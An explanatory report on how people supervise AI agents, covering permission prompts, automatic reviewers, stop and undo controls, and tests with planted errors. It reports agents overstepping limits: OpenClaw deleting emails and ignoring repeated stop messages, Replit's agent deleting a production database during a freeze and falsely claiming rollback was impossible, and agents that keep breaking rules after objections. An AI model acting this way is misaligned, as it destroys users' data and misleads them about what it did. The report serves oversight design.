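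Willison accepts that automatic review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he points out that it still missed 11% of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to attacks, and he prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Anthropic, which sells the product it tested, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

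### Standing rules in a simulated day

In August 2026, Yan had 113 people who had never worked in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and follow-up tasks. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

Thirty-four participants approved or refused every action. Another 44 had automatic review, which allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the participant. The remaining 35 first set four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

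Standing rules gave the weakest protection. Participants with rules blocked 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% for per-action approval and 54% for automatic review. After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automatic review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

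The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which only postponed the decision until an ordinary prompt appeared. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Private information is the clearest example. Every attempt to read it was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything legitimate, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

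People with rules approved 67% of the overreach they saw, while people asked to approve each action let through 40%. This difference is harder to explain. People who chose "never" for a kind of action saw no prompts for it, so more permissive participants saw a disproportionate share of the prompts. But this can't explain the overall result, because the 40% of overreach that the group with rules blocked already includes the automatic blocks. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test that.

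Rules reduced the number of prompts per person from 18 to about 11. Total time, including writing the rules, was 129 seconds instead of 142, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants felt about equally in control with all three designs, so a user's sense of control is a poor measure of protection.

Yan recruited some later participants only for the group with rules, which weakens the random assignment. The initial randomised sample gave similar results, but it included only 16 people in that group.

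### Why the two studies rank the designs differently

Automatic review did far better than people in Anthropic's study and slightly worse in Yan's. The main reason is that Anthropic's reviewer could block an action, while Yan's could only allow it or ask the participant. Yan's reviewer sent all seven overreach actions to participants, who approved them 46% of the time, so the 54% catch rate measures human judgement. If the reviewer had blocked everything it was unsure about, it would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.

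Harmful actions were also much more common in Yan's study. For context, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*). Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from an online game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands under time pressure (*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*).

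| Test | Share of actions that were harmful or overreach | People's catch rate | False block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Wauters, game | About 34% | About 66% | No overall figure |
| Anthropic, one dangerous command per session | Very low | 14% | Not reported |

People caught far more threats when they had reason to expect them. Wauters's players knew there were threats, but their vigilance also led them to block safe commands, including a harmless configuration command that they blocked 59% of the time. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The four tests in the table differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of how often threats appear, but a catch rate from a test full of threats probably overstates the share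 people would catch in ordinary work.

Anthropic also showed professionals a technical command, while Yan described everyday actions in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved. The overreaching actions in Yan's study were not always harmful. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, and some may have welcomed this. Excluding that call raises their catch rate for overreach from 60% to 68%.

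Kiro's new review system first applies any rules the user has written. A model then checks the actions that no rule covers, and it can allow the action, block it or ask the user. During a week of use inside Amazon, rules settled about 70% of actions and the model reviewed the rest. It sent about 2% of those to the user, or roughly 6 in every 1,000 actions overall. In the earlier sample, Kiro asked before 158 of every 1,000 tool calls, although the users were different. Giri and Raina don't report how often the new system allowed harmful actions or blocked safe ones, so it isn't known how asking less often affects safety.

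### What a prompt should show

Hossain and colleagues studied requests that look harmless unless the user knows what happened earlier. In their main example, a user wants an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals from invoices. The agent instead builds a file from the raw invoice rows and asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, but the request doesn't show what is in the file.

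Each of four groups of 20 people saw a different prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Acceptable requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
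| The same facts, plus one statement of their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The statement of consequences, which explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, may have helped further. The adjusted drop in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a drop of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. The statement didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with or without it.

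Better prompts also made people slightly more likely to refuse acceptable requests. Compared with the simplest prompt, the fullest one raised refusals by 31 percentage points for unsafe requests and by 6 for acceptable ones, so people were refusing selectively.

The software also has to work out the consequence correctly. In scripted tests, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring program identified 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and flagged six as lacking enough evidence to judge. A prompt should show when evidence is missing, because users may otherwise assume the action is safe.

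### A procedure for wording, grouping and placing prompts

The developer has already sorted actions by how much harm they could do and whether asking permission is worth interrupting the user. The steps below explain how to turn that list into permission requests.

1. **Remove what the agent doesn't need.** The shop's agent can have a database account that deactivates codes but can't delete them. Nobody then has to catch a mistaken deletion at a prompt. The remaining steps assume that the shopkeeper sometimes needs permanent deletion.

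2. **Settle routine decisions with narrow rules.** The agent may always read the table of codes and may never export customer addresses. If the shopkeeper chooses "ask", the screen should give examples of the requests that will follow and estimate how many to expect. Yan suggests that after repeated approvals, a tool could propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference. The tool should therefore ask the user to confirm the new rule and never offer one for permanent deletion.

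3. **Let automatic review act before the user does.** The reviewer should block clear overreach and send the user only the cases it can't settle, with a note of what it doesn't know. A reviewer that passes every doubtful action to a person depends on that person's attention, as Yan's did. The developer should measure its false blocks on ordinary jobs before relying on it.

4. **Ask at the point where the effect is known and nothing has changed yet.** Zhou and colleagues used confirmation at the end of a task as their baseline because it was the usual practice, but that is too late for a deletion. In the shop, the right moment is after the agent has selected the rows. If the agent lacks a fact, it should ask for the fact instead of for approval. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65% wanted a check before changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when instructions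 were ambiguous.

5. **Group actions that need the same decision.** Two hundred deletions should produce one request, with any unusual codes listed separately. An email to customers needs its own request, because someone might want the deletion and not the email. For file edits, Zhong and colleagues built a system that holds an agent's changes aside until the user has reviewed them together. That doesn't work for an action such as reading a password, which nobody can take back, so their system asks about sensitive files at the time.

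6. **Write the request in the order in which the user has to think.** Hossain and colleagues recommend restating the user's own words, naming the exact action, giving its combined consequence and linking each claim to its evidence. For the shop, the request could read:

> You asked: "Remove the expired discount codes."
>
> The agent wants to permanently delete 200 codes that expire before 01:00 on 1 December. Nobody can restore them without a backup.
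>
> Customers used 31 of these codes today. The expiry times have no time zone.
>
> See the 31 codes · See all 200 codes and the query

The harness can produce every line from the request, the query and the shop's records. The agent's explanation can go behind another link. The permission request should not describe the codes as "expired" outside the quotation, because the shopkeeper has to check whether they are.

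7. **Offer answers that match what the user might want.** "Yes" and "No" are not enough here. The shopkeeper may want to choose individual codes, deactivate all 200, refuse this deletion or rule out deletion for the whole job. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends separating the refusal of one action from the refusal of an approach. If the shopkeeper rules out deletion altogether, the harness should enforce that for the rest of the job and not merely pass it to the model as a message.

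8. **Tie the approval to what the user saw.** The harness should save the list of codes with the answer and delete only those. If the agent changes the query or the list afterwards, the old approval no longer applies and the harness has to ask again.

9. **Count the requests.** At the 33 seconds that people took over Hossain and colleagues' fullest prompt, 50 requests a day would take about 28 minutes, and few people would keep reading them so carefully. If the shopkeeper gets more than a handful, the developer should return to the first three steps before shortening the text.

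## Letting users interrupt, correct and undo the agent's work

Even a careful shopkeeper will sometimes approve the wrong deletion, and automatic review will sometimes let one through. The shopkeeper then has to stop the agent, change its instructions or repair the damage. An incident from February 2026 shows how hard it can be to stop an agent.

### When the agent does not stop

The safety researcher whose emails the agent deleted in Yan's example was Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through a chat app. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. Yue then told it to suggest what to delete or archive in her real inbox and to wait for her approval. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced,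 she explained that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction.

Her screenshot shows the agent deleting emails with one command after another. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent stopped only when she killed all the processes on that machine.

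Yue had no stop control that she could rely on from her phone. A typed message can fail because the harness may hold it until the running tool call finishes, and the model then has to read it, interpret it as an order and follow it. An enforced stop doesn't depend on those steps, because the harness's own code blocks any new tool call or model call.

Public accounts don't establish why Yue's messages failed. OpenClaw already recognised some stop phrases, and its release notes for a test version dated 24 February list two new ones, "stop openclaw" and exactly "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes don't mention the incident, but the harness had probably passed those two messages to the model as ordinary text, and different wording might have worked. A stop phrase must still be the whole message, because a sentence that contains it may mean something else. A button is safer, since someone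 in a panic shouldn't have to guess which words work.

### Pause, stop, redirect and take over

Pausing holds the work so it can continue later, and stopping ends it. Redirecting changes the goal or method while the agent keeps working. In a takeover, the user does part of the job themselves. Feng and colleagues point out that such controls also depend on how the system handles actions that are under way or have just finished. The table gives a possible specification.

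| | Pause | Stop | Redirect | Take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step in progress | Runs to the next safe point | Cancels cleanly, or finishes if cancelling would do more harm | Finishes, unless the new instruction forbids it | Finishes or cancels before the user gets control |
| Queued actions | Wait | The harness discards them and closes open approval requests | The agent plans them again, and old approvals lapse | Wait, with the list on screen |
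| Subagents | Pause too | Stop too | Receive the new instruction or stop | Lose write access to whatever the user is editing |
| Scheduled jobs | Wait for the user to resume | The harness cancels those this task created and lists any others | The harness checks them against the new instruction | Wait if they affect the same records |

Scheduled jobs are easy to forget. If the shop's agent has set up a job that removes expired codes at two in the morning, ending the conversation doesn't cancel it, and the job may repeat the mistake overnight.

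In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) turns requirements like these into tests. After a stop, no tool call or model request may start, open approval requests must close, subagents must stop, and the model must later receive a true account of what happened. Joshi recommends checking for a stop before every tool call and model request, because checking only once per step can let a tool call start after the stop. If an approval request stays on screen, a late click on "Allow" may still run the action.

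Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, failed one of these tests. When Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command, Crewroom immediately reported "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command kept running and made its change. A harness therefore has to end the command and every process the command started, and confirm that they have ended, before it reports a stop. Closing the agent's program may not cancel a query that a database server has already received, so the shop's harness should also send the server a cancel request.

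### Why stopping halfway can do more damage

Suppose the shopkeeper asks the agent to replace the 40 sale codes with 40 new ones, and the agent deletes the old codes first. Pressing stop before the agent creates the new ones would do more harm than letting it finish, because the sale would have no working codes.

Partly finished work is also harder to repair. If the agent deletes 200 codes one at a time, at 20 a second, a stop after three seconds leaves 60 deleted and 140 in place, and somebody has to work out which are which. A database transaction avoids this by applying a group of changes together or not at all. The database discards every change if the stop arrives before the transaction is complete. After that, all the changes are in place and the user needs an undo.

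Many jobs, such as moving files between two online services, can't run inside one transaction. For these, the developer has to choose points where the agent can safely stop, for example after each file has arrived and before the agent deletes the original. The screen should read "Stopping after this file" until the work has stopped, then list what changed. The user also needs a way to force an immediate stop, because the current step may be the harmful one.

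### How well agents follow corrections

A user who only wants to change the order of a report can send the agent a steering message instead of stopping it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that a steering message in Claude Code waits for running tool calls to finish and then reaches the model, often within the same turn. An interruption discards the rest of the turn, and the agent may have to redo some of its reasoning. In *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents on different devices, the program accepts or rejects each steering message at a safe point and acknowledges it. The acknowledgement is worth copying because without it, a shopkeeper who writes "leave tonight's sale codes alone" can't tell whether the message arrived before the deletion.

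Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, measured how agents respond when a user changes a request mid-task. They gave six models 165 web tasks, such as shopping or managing an online store, and sent a message changing the request about 60% of the way through. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, meeting the final request in 91 tasks (55%). Without the message, it would have met that request in only 22. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 44% and Mistral Large 3 reached 23%. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the message.

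An agent can accept a correction and still fail a hard task, so a 55% success rate doesn't mean that it followed 55% of the corrections. The result also comes from web tasks and models from 2025. For coding agents, *RealCLI* (2026) compared task outcomes with and without a scripted user who revealed information during the work. In Claude Code, Opus 5 scored 0.2 percentage points higher with the user, DeepSeek V4.1 scored 1.0 points higher and Kimi K3 scored 8.9 points higher. The overall scores don't measure how often each model ignored a message.

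Records of real work with agents contain many corrections by users. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions, one user asked for a change to a README file, but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined the SWE-chat sessions with others and used a language model to find 16,118 cases in which a developer objected to something the agent had done.

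Only 1,504 of those cases had a visible resolution. Of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.5%, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. The logs don't show how the other 14,614 cases ended, so agents could have fixed the problem after an objection in anywhere from 9% to 99% of all cases.

Tang and colleagues found that the agent had broken an explicit rule in 38% of cases, and in 49% of cases involving command-line agents. Some agents kept breaking a rule after the developer had objected several times. The harness should therefore enforce a correction such as "don't touch tonight's codes", just as it would enforce a ban on deletion.

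Counting corrections is useful because two agents can produce equally good code while one needs far more help. *SWE-Together* (2026) counts each explicit correction as 1 and each nudge as 0.2, so an agent that needs two corrections and five nudges scores 3. A low score is good only if the work is right, since an agent that nobody checks also receives no corrections.

### How to build an undo

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business software community SaaStr, described on X how Replit's coding agent had deleted his production database during a code freeze, even though he had told it to change nothing. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development and production databases.

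Lemkin lacked a freeze that the software enforced and an undo that he could find and use without asking the agent. A stop button would not have helped him, because the deletion was over before he knew about it. A working rollback existed, but the agent's false answer might have led him to give up on it.

**Checkpoints** can be used for undo as well as debugging, but undo requires restoring both the agent's context and the outside data. If the harness reverses a deletion by restoring only the database, the agent's history still records the deletion, and the agent may plan its next steps as if the data were still gone. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the two together and gives the agent information from its earlier attempt so it can avoid repeating the mistake.

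Going back to a checkpoint can also repeat a payment. *ACRFence* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends Bob $500, then crashes when Bob's receipt service returns a faulty reply. The framework goes back to the checkpoint before the payment. The model then requests the payment again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000 in total. The harness should therefore create the reference number itself and save it outside the checkpoint, along with a log of completed payments.

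**Version control** keeps a history of file changes, but undoing the last change can remove someone else's. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this with Git, the most common version control system. After an agent saved a change and a colleague saved another, the usual undo command removed the colleague's change from the current history and left the agent's in place. Checking first that the agent's change was still the latest prevented this.

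**Staged changes** and **delayed sending** allow time to check an action before it takes effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Cordon, a research system that works on a separate copy of the data and holds outgoing messages in an outbox until they pass its checks. If the shop held every customer email for ten minutes, the shopkeeper could cancel a wrong one before it was sent. The delay helps only if someone looks at the outbox in that time, and it would be a nuisance for messages such as password resets.

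**Compensating actions** make up for steps that can't be reversed. *POLAR* (2026) traces their use in agents to the Saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987. The developer pairs each step of a long job with an action that counteracts it, such as cancelling a booking. If a later step fails, the software runs these actions in reverse order. They can fail too, for instance when the cancellation deadline has passed, so the tool has to report which ones worked.

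Few agents can do all this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability among the systems it covers.

### Restoring 40 codes and keeping the orders

Suppose the agent deletes the 200 codes at 17:00 and the shopkeeper notices at 19:00. The shop has a backup from 16:55 and has taken 85 orders since then. Restoring the whole backup would bring back the 40 sale codes, but it would also erase the 85 orders and return the 160 expired codes the shopkeeper wanted to remove.

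Waghmare and Sufi produced the same kind of loss in small experiments. In a test database, an agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Removing the table to undo the agent's work returned the database to its original state but destroyed the new row. With text files, restoring the old version erased later edits in all eight tests. Merging the versions kept those edits when they were in a different paragraph. When both people had changed the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

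The shop therefore needs an undo for individual rows.

1. **Save the rows before deleting them.** The harness copies all 200 complete rows, with their original identifiers, to a separate table in the same transaction as the deletion. If the copy fails, so does the deletion.
2. **Select the rows to restore.** The tool reads the saved expiry times as Los Angeles time and finds the 40 that had not passed at 17:00. The shopkeeper checks the names.
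3. **Look for later changes.** The shopkeeper may already have recreated three popular codes by hand, perhaps with a different discount. The tool should show both versions and ask which to keep.
4. **Restore the rows in one transaction.** Keeping the original identifiers means that old orders still point to the right codes.
5. **Check the result.** The 40 codes should work, the 160 expired ones should still be gone, and all 85 orders should still be there.

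If the harness saved no copies, the developer can load the backup into a separate database and copy the 40 rows from there. This takes longer, and the codes expire at 23:59. After that, restoring them would not help, and the shopkeeper would have to extend the sale instead. As a compensating action for customers who have already left the checkout, the shop could email those it can identify and offer them the discount.

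### Which actions a user can reverse

Whether an action can be undone helps determine whether an agent should ask before taking it, and this depends on more than the type of action. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. The tool must have a full record of that state, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Under the third condition, deleting a live discount code is no longer fully reversible once a customer tries to use it.

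| Action | Class | What the undo depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a private file | Reversible | A saved version and a check for later edits |
| Move an email to the trash | Reversible | The mail service has not yet emptied the trash |
| Delete database rows | Reversible with a saved copy, otherwise irreversible | Complete rows and a check for later changes |
| Charge a customer twice | Compensable | A refund, and perhaps an apology |
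| Order too much stock | Compensable | The supplier accepts a cancellation or return at a known cost |
| Email all customers | Irreversible | A correction can follow, but people have read the first message |
| Send customer addresses to an outside service | Irreversible | Nobody can be sure that the service has deleted every copy |

Some actions are hard to classify. If the agent refunds the wrong order, the shop can ask for the money back, but the customer may refuse. Waghmare and Sufi have a separate class, "hard to recover", for actions whose recovery depends on another person.

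They also labelled 536 real agent tools, with help from AI, and classed 62% as changing nothing and 21% as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were more severe. Such labels are unreliable because the same action can be reversible in one case and not in another. For example, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three recovered text from a rich editor. A developer should therefore test the undo for each action before letting the agent rely on it.

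### Designing for intervention

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, groups these controls under the idea of intervention, a temporary change to what an automated system does. An emergency stop, by contrast, shuts the system down completely, and a reconfiguration changes it permanently. On an office coffee machine, for example, adding extra water to one cup is an intervention, and changing the amount for everybody is a reconfiguration.

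Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by how much planning they need. The simplest is to interrupt the system or reject a decision. At the next levels, users take detailed control, change a rule or a piece of data for the current case, or try out a change to see what happens. The hardest interventions affect future cases or several connected systems. The shopkeeper could correct the time zone for one clean-up, which is level 3. If they had to do this every week, the developer should correct the column description permanently.

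The chapter sets seven requirements for an interface that supports such interventions. The right-hand column applies them to the shop.

| Requirement | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Information for deciding whether and how to intervene | The selected codes, and what a stop would leave unfinished |
| A clear beginning and end, and clarity about who is in control | A notice to all staff that the agent is paused and who is editing the codes |
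| Controls that are quick to reach and easy to use | A stop button on the shopkeeper's phone |
| A quick way to end the intervention and undo its effects | "Resume" and "Undo my change" |
| A record of interventions and their effects | A log of who stopped the agent, and why |
| A choice between kinds of intervention | Refuse the deletion, edit the list or change the time zone for this job |
| Separate access to what the system senses, decides and does | Correct the expiry times, the rule for choosing codes or the deletion itself |

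Herrmann derived the levels and requirements from theory and earlier design principles, and acknowledges that no empirical study has produced such a list. No complete interface of this kind exists yet. Testing one is difficult because people intervene when something unexpected happens, and researchers can't easily reproduce unexpected events.

Herrmann describes truck drivers who switch off an automatic braking system near motorway entrances and sometimes forget to switch it on again, and proposes a button that restores the system after a set time. The timer makes sense for brakes because the truck is safer when they are on. But if the shop's agent is deleting the wrong codes, a timer could restart the deletion while the shopkeeper is still looking for the mistake, so the agent should stay paused until the shopkeeper resumes it.

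## Testing whether people can supervise the agent

Even with a clear permission request and a working undo, the shopkeeper may still miss the 40 live codes. To find out whether people notice such errors, testers have to show people like the shopkeeper a run that goes wrong and record what they do. A product team can run this test before release, and an outside assessor can repeat it later.

### A test with planted errors

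The test needs a copy of the shop's database, a clock set to 17:00 on 30 November and people who might use the product. The developers shouldn't take part, because they know where the faults are. The tester edits some of the recorded model responses to contain realistic errors, and the harness replays the whole recording against the copy so that everyone supervises the same run. Before anyone starts, the tester writes down which actions are wrong and what results would count as a pass.

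1. **Predict the next action.** The tester pauses the run at several points and asks what the agent will do next and which records it will change. A shopkeeper who expects tonight's sale codes to survive the deletion has misunderstood the job.
2. **Find the planted errors.** Participants approve, refuse and correct actions as they normally would, and most of the actions are sound. A catch counts only if the participant can point to the error, explain it and prevent or correct it.
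3. **Stop a run.** Without warning, the agent begins a harmful series of changes, and the participant has to halt it.
4. **Restore the earlier state.** The participant repairs the damage without a developer's help, while new orders continue to arrive.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy | Correct predictions ÷ all predictions | Ignoring easy guesses. If 70% of steps only read data, always answering "read" scores 70% |
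| Catch rate | Planted errors stopped or corrected ÷ all planted errors | Reporting it alone. Someone who blocks everything scores 100% |
| False block rate | Sound actions blocked ÷ all sound actions | Including too few sound actions to measure it |
| Time to effective stop | Time from the error's appearance on screen to the agent's last change | Stopping the clock when the user presses the button |
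| Completeness of restoration | Share of the damage repaired, and share of later legitimate changes kept | Combining the two shares |
| Total supervision time | All time spent reading, answering, correcting and repairing | Counting only the time spent on prompts |

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* separates incidents where nobody had time to intervene from those where somebody tried to stop the agent and failed. The tester should record which one happened, because the two need different fixes. If an agent deletes all 200 codes in ten seconds and participants take 12 seconds to notice the mistake, a better stop button won't help, and the agent has to pause before deleting.

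Restoration needs separate scores for the sale codes recovered and the later orders kept, because a participant who reloads the whole backup recovers all 40 codes but loses all 85 orders. Supervision time is most useful when compared with the time the job takes by hand. If the shopkeeper could delete the expired codes in ten minutes but spends 15 supervising the agent, the job takes five minutes longer with the agent.

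### Why satisfaction and approval counts are poor substitutes

Surveys and counts of approvals don't measure whether people catch errors, though they would be much cheaper than this test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants had been told that these checks covered only basic functions.

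Users fixed the error in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether they had fixed the error or missed it. A survey would therefore have shown that users were satisfied and confident even when they were handing over faulty code.

Counting participants' checks would also have been misleading. In 65 of the 71 attempts, they did more than run the required checks, but only 35 attempts produced evidence that could expose the error. One program, for instance, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance wouldn't have been zero. In five attempts, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen.

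Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more useful. Among the 16 people who fixed one hidden error and missed the other, the average rating was 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. A rating below a person's usual one may therefore be a warning sign, but comparing ratings between people is of little use.

An approval count doesn't show whether a reviewer refused the right requests. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 970. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 970, but on average stops only about one of the harmful ones.

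### What 14 catches out of 20 can establish

Suppose participants catch 14 of 20 planted errors, a catch rate of 70%. Wilson's formula, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95% interval of

[0.70 + 1.96²/40 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/20 + 1.96²/1,600)] / (1 + 1.96²/20),

or 48.1% to 85.5%. The true rate could be slightly under half or about six in seven. If the same people blocked 6 of 80 sound actions, the false block rate is 7.5%, with an interval of 3.5% to 15.4%. To narrow the catch rate to within about five points either way, the tester would need some 320 planted errors. Distinguishing a display with a 70% catch rate from one with 50% takes about 90 errors for each.

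The formula assumes 20 independent results. If five people each saw the same four errors, the real uncertainty is probably larger, because some errors are much harder to notice than others. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the share of people who fixed the error ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A team that happened to plant only easy errors would overestimate how well people catch errors in general.

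People also behave differently once they know what to look for. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier code had performed. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task came straight after one with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The last group had only six people, so this is weak evidence that an obvious failure briefly makes people more alert, but it is still a good reason to vary the order of tasks.

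One test can't settle whether people can supervise a product. The team should repeat the test with new errors and new participants after each major change to the model or display. It should also retest some of the same people after months of ordinary use, because their ability to supervise the product may have changed.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why that ability might decline. Writing about industrial plants, with examples from aircraft, she argued that designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators whatever the designers could not automate. Usually that means watching the system and taking over when it fails.

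Taking over an automated process requires skills that fade without use. A shopkeeper who hasn't edited a discount code for a year, for example, may have forgotten that expiry times are in local time. Taking over also requires understanding what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone answering an alarm doesn't have that time.

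Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. She also called it "an impossible task" for a person to check a computer's decisions as they happen if the computer decides faster and uses more information.

She proposed letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also said automatic systems should fail in obvious ways. Her last irony was that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

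### Does using agents weaken supervision?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing is happening with AI agents, and that extended use wears down the attention, judgement and expertise people need to supervise them. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve plans that read smoothly, developers train agents on those approvals, and the agents learn to write plans that are easy to skim.

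Mitchell and colleagues cite little direct evidence on agents. Much of it comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), for which Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at Microsoft. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning while it worked. One had spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the agent's code just to change something like a font size. The interviews show that developers can become unfamiliar with code they didn't write, but not that anyone's ability declined, because nobody measured it before and after. Mitchell and colleagues also cite personal accounts, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post.

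Their evidence that skills and attention decline comes mainly from other settings, including an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot, and decades of research on operators of automated systems. The mechanism may well apply to people supervising agents, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, so people who lost skill in the language would probably fix fewer errors. People who often delegated work to agents did no worse than people who rarely did. But the study had 36 participants and no record of how good each had been before using agents, so it can't rule out that delegating erodes skill.

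#### The proposed remedies

Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies, and the evidence for each is mostly borrowed too.

An extra step before approval can make people think about the decision first. For example, the shopkeeper might have to write down which codes to remove before seeing the agent's list. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such measures can reduce over-reliance on AI advice, though users may dislike them. The experiment studied how people accept advice, which is a simpler task than supervising a long run.

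A tool can support situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on, for example by grouping related changes and drawing attention to the important ones. PISTA, the spreadsheet tool, improved people's understanding of the agent's work but did not clearly increase the number of problems they found.

Mitchell and colleagues base their advice on rotation and breaks on research into attention and the monitoring of automation. Their advice on keeping up skills is similar to Bainbridge's: people should regularly do the underlying task without AI. They report no trial of either measure with people supervising agents. The shopkeeper could practice in little time by doing one clean-up a month by hand, but a company that bought agents to replace such work may resist paying people to do it.

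They would also plant known errors, which they call canaries, in everyday work, and give a person who misses them a break or retraining. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling users about the tests in advance, and revealing each one right after the user responds, should reduce that problem. The planted action must do nothing if the user approves it.

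Keeping canaries rare makes the test realistic but slow. If one in every 100 requests is a canary, a user who makes ten requests a day takes 200 working days to see 20. A group of 20 such users sees 20 in ten days, but that is only about one each, which is little evidence about any individual. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this testing is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

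### The case for handing over routine checks

If people are bad at routine checks, another option is to automate those checks. Suppose the shopkeeper has 30 minutes a day to review 100 requests, or 18 seconds for each. If automatic review settles 95 of them, the shopkeeper can spend six minutes on each of the other five, which is enough to read a plan properly or check a list of deletions.

Bainbridge supports part of this argument. She concluded that because people can't watch for rare faults, an automatic alarm has to do it. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the automatic reviewer caught far more of the dangerous commands than the people did. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied had already moved in this direction on their own. They broke work into small tasks, agreed on a plan with the agent, mostly ignored the agent while it ran, and reviewed the result.

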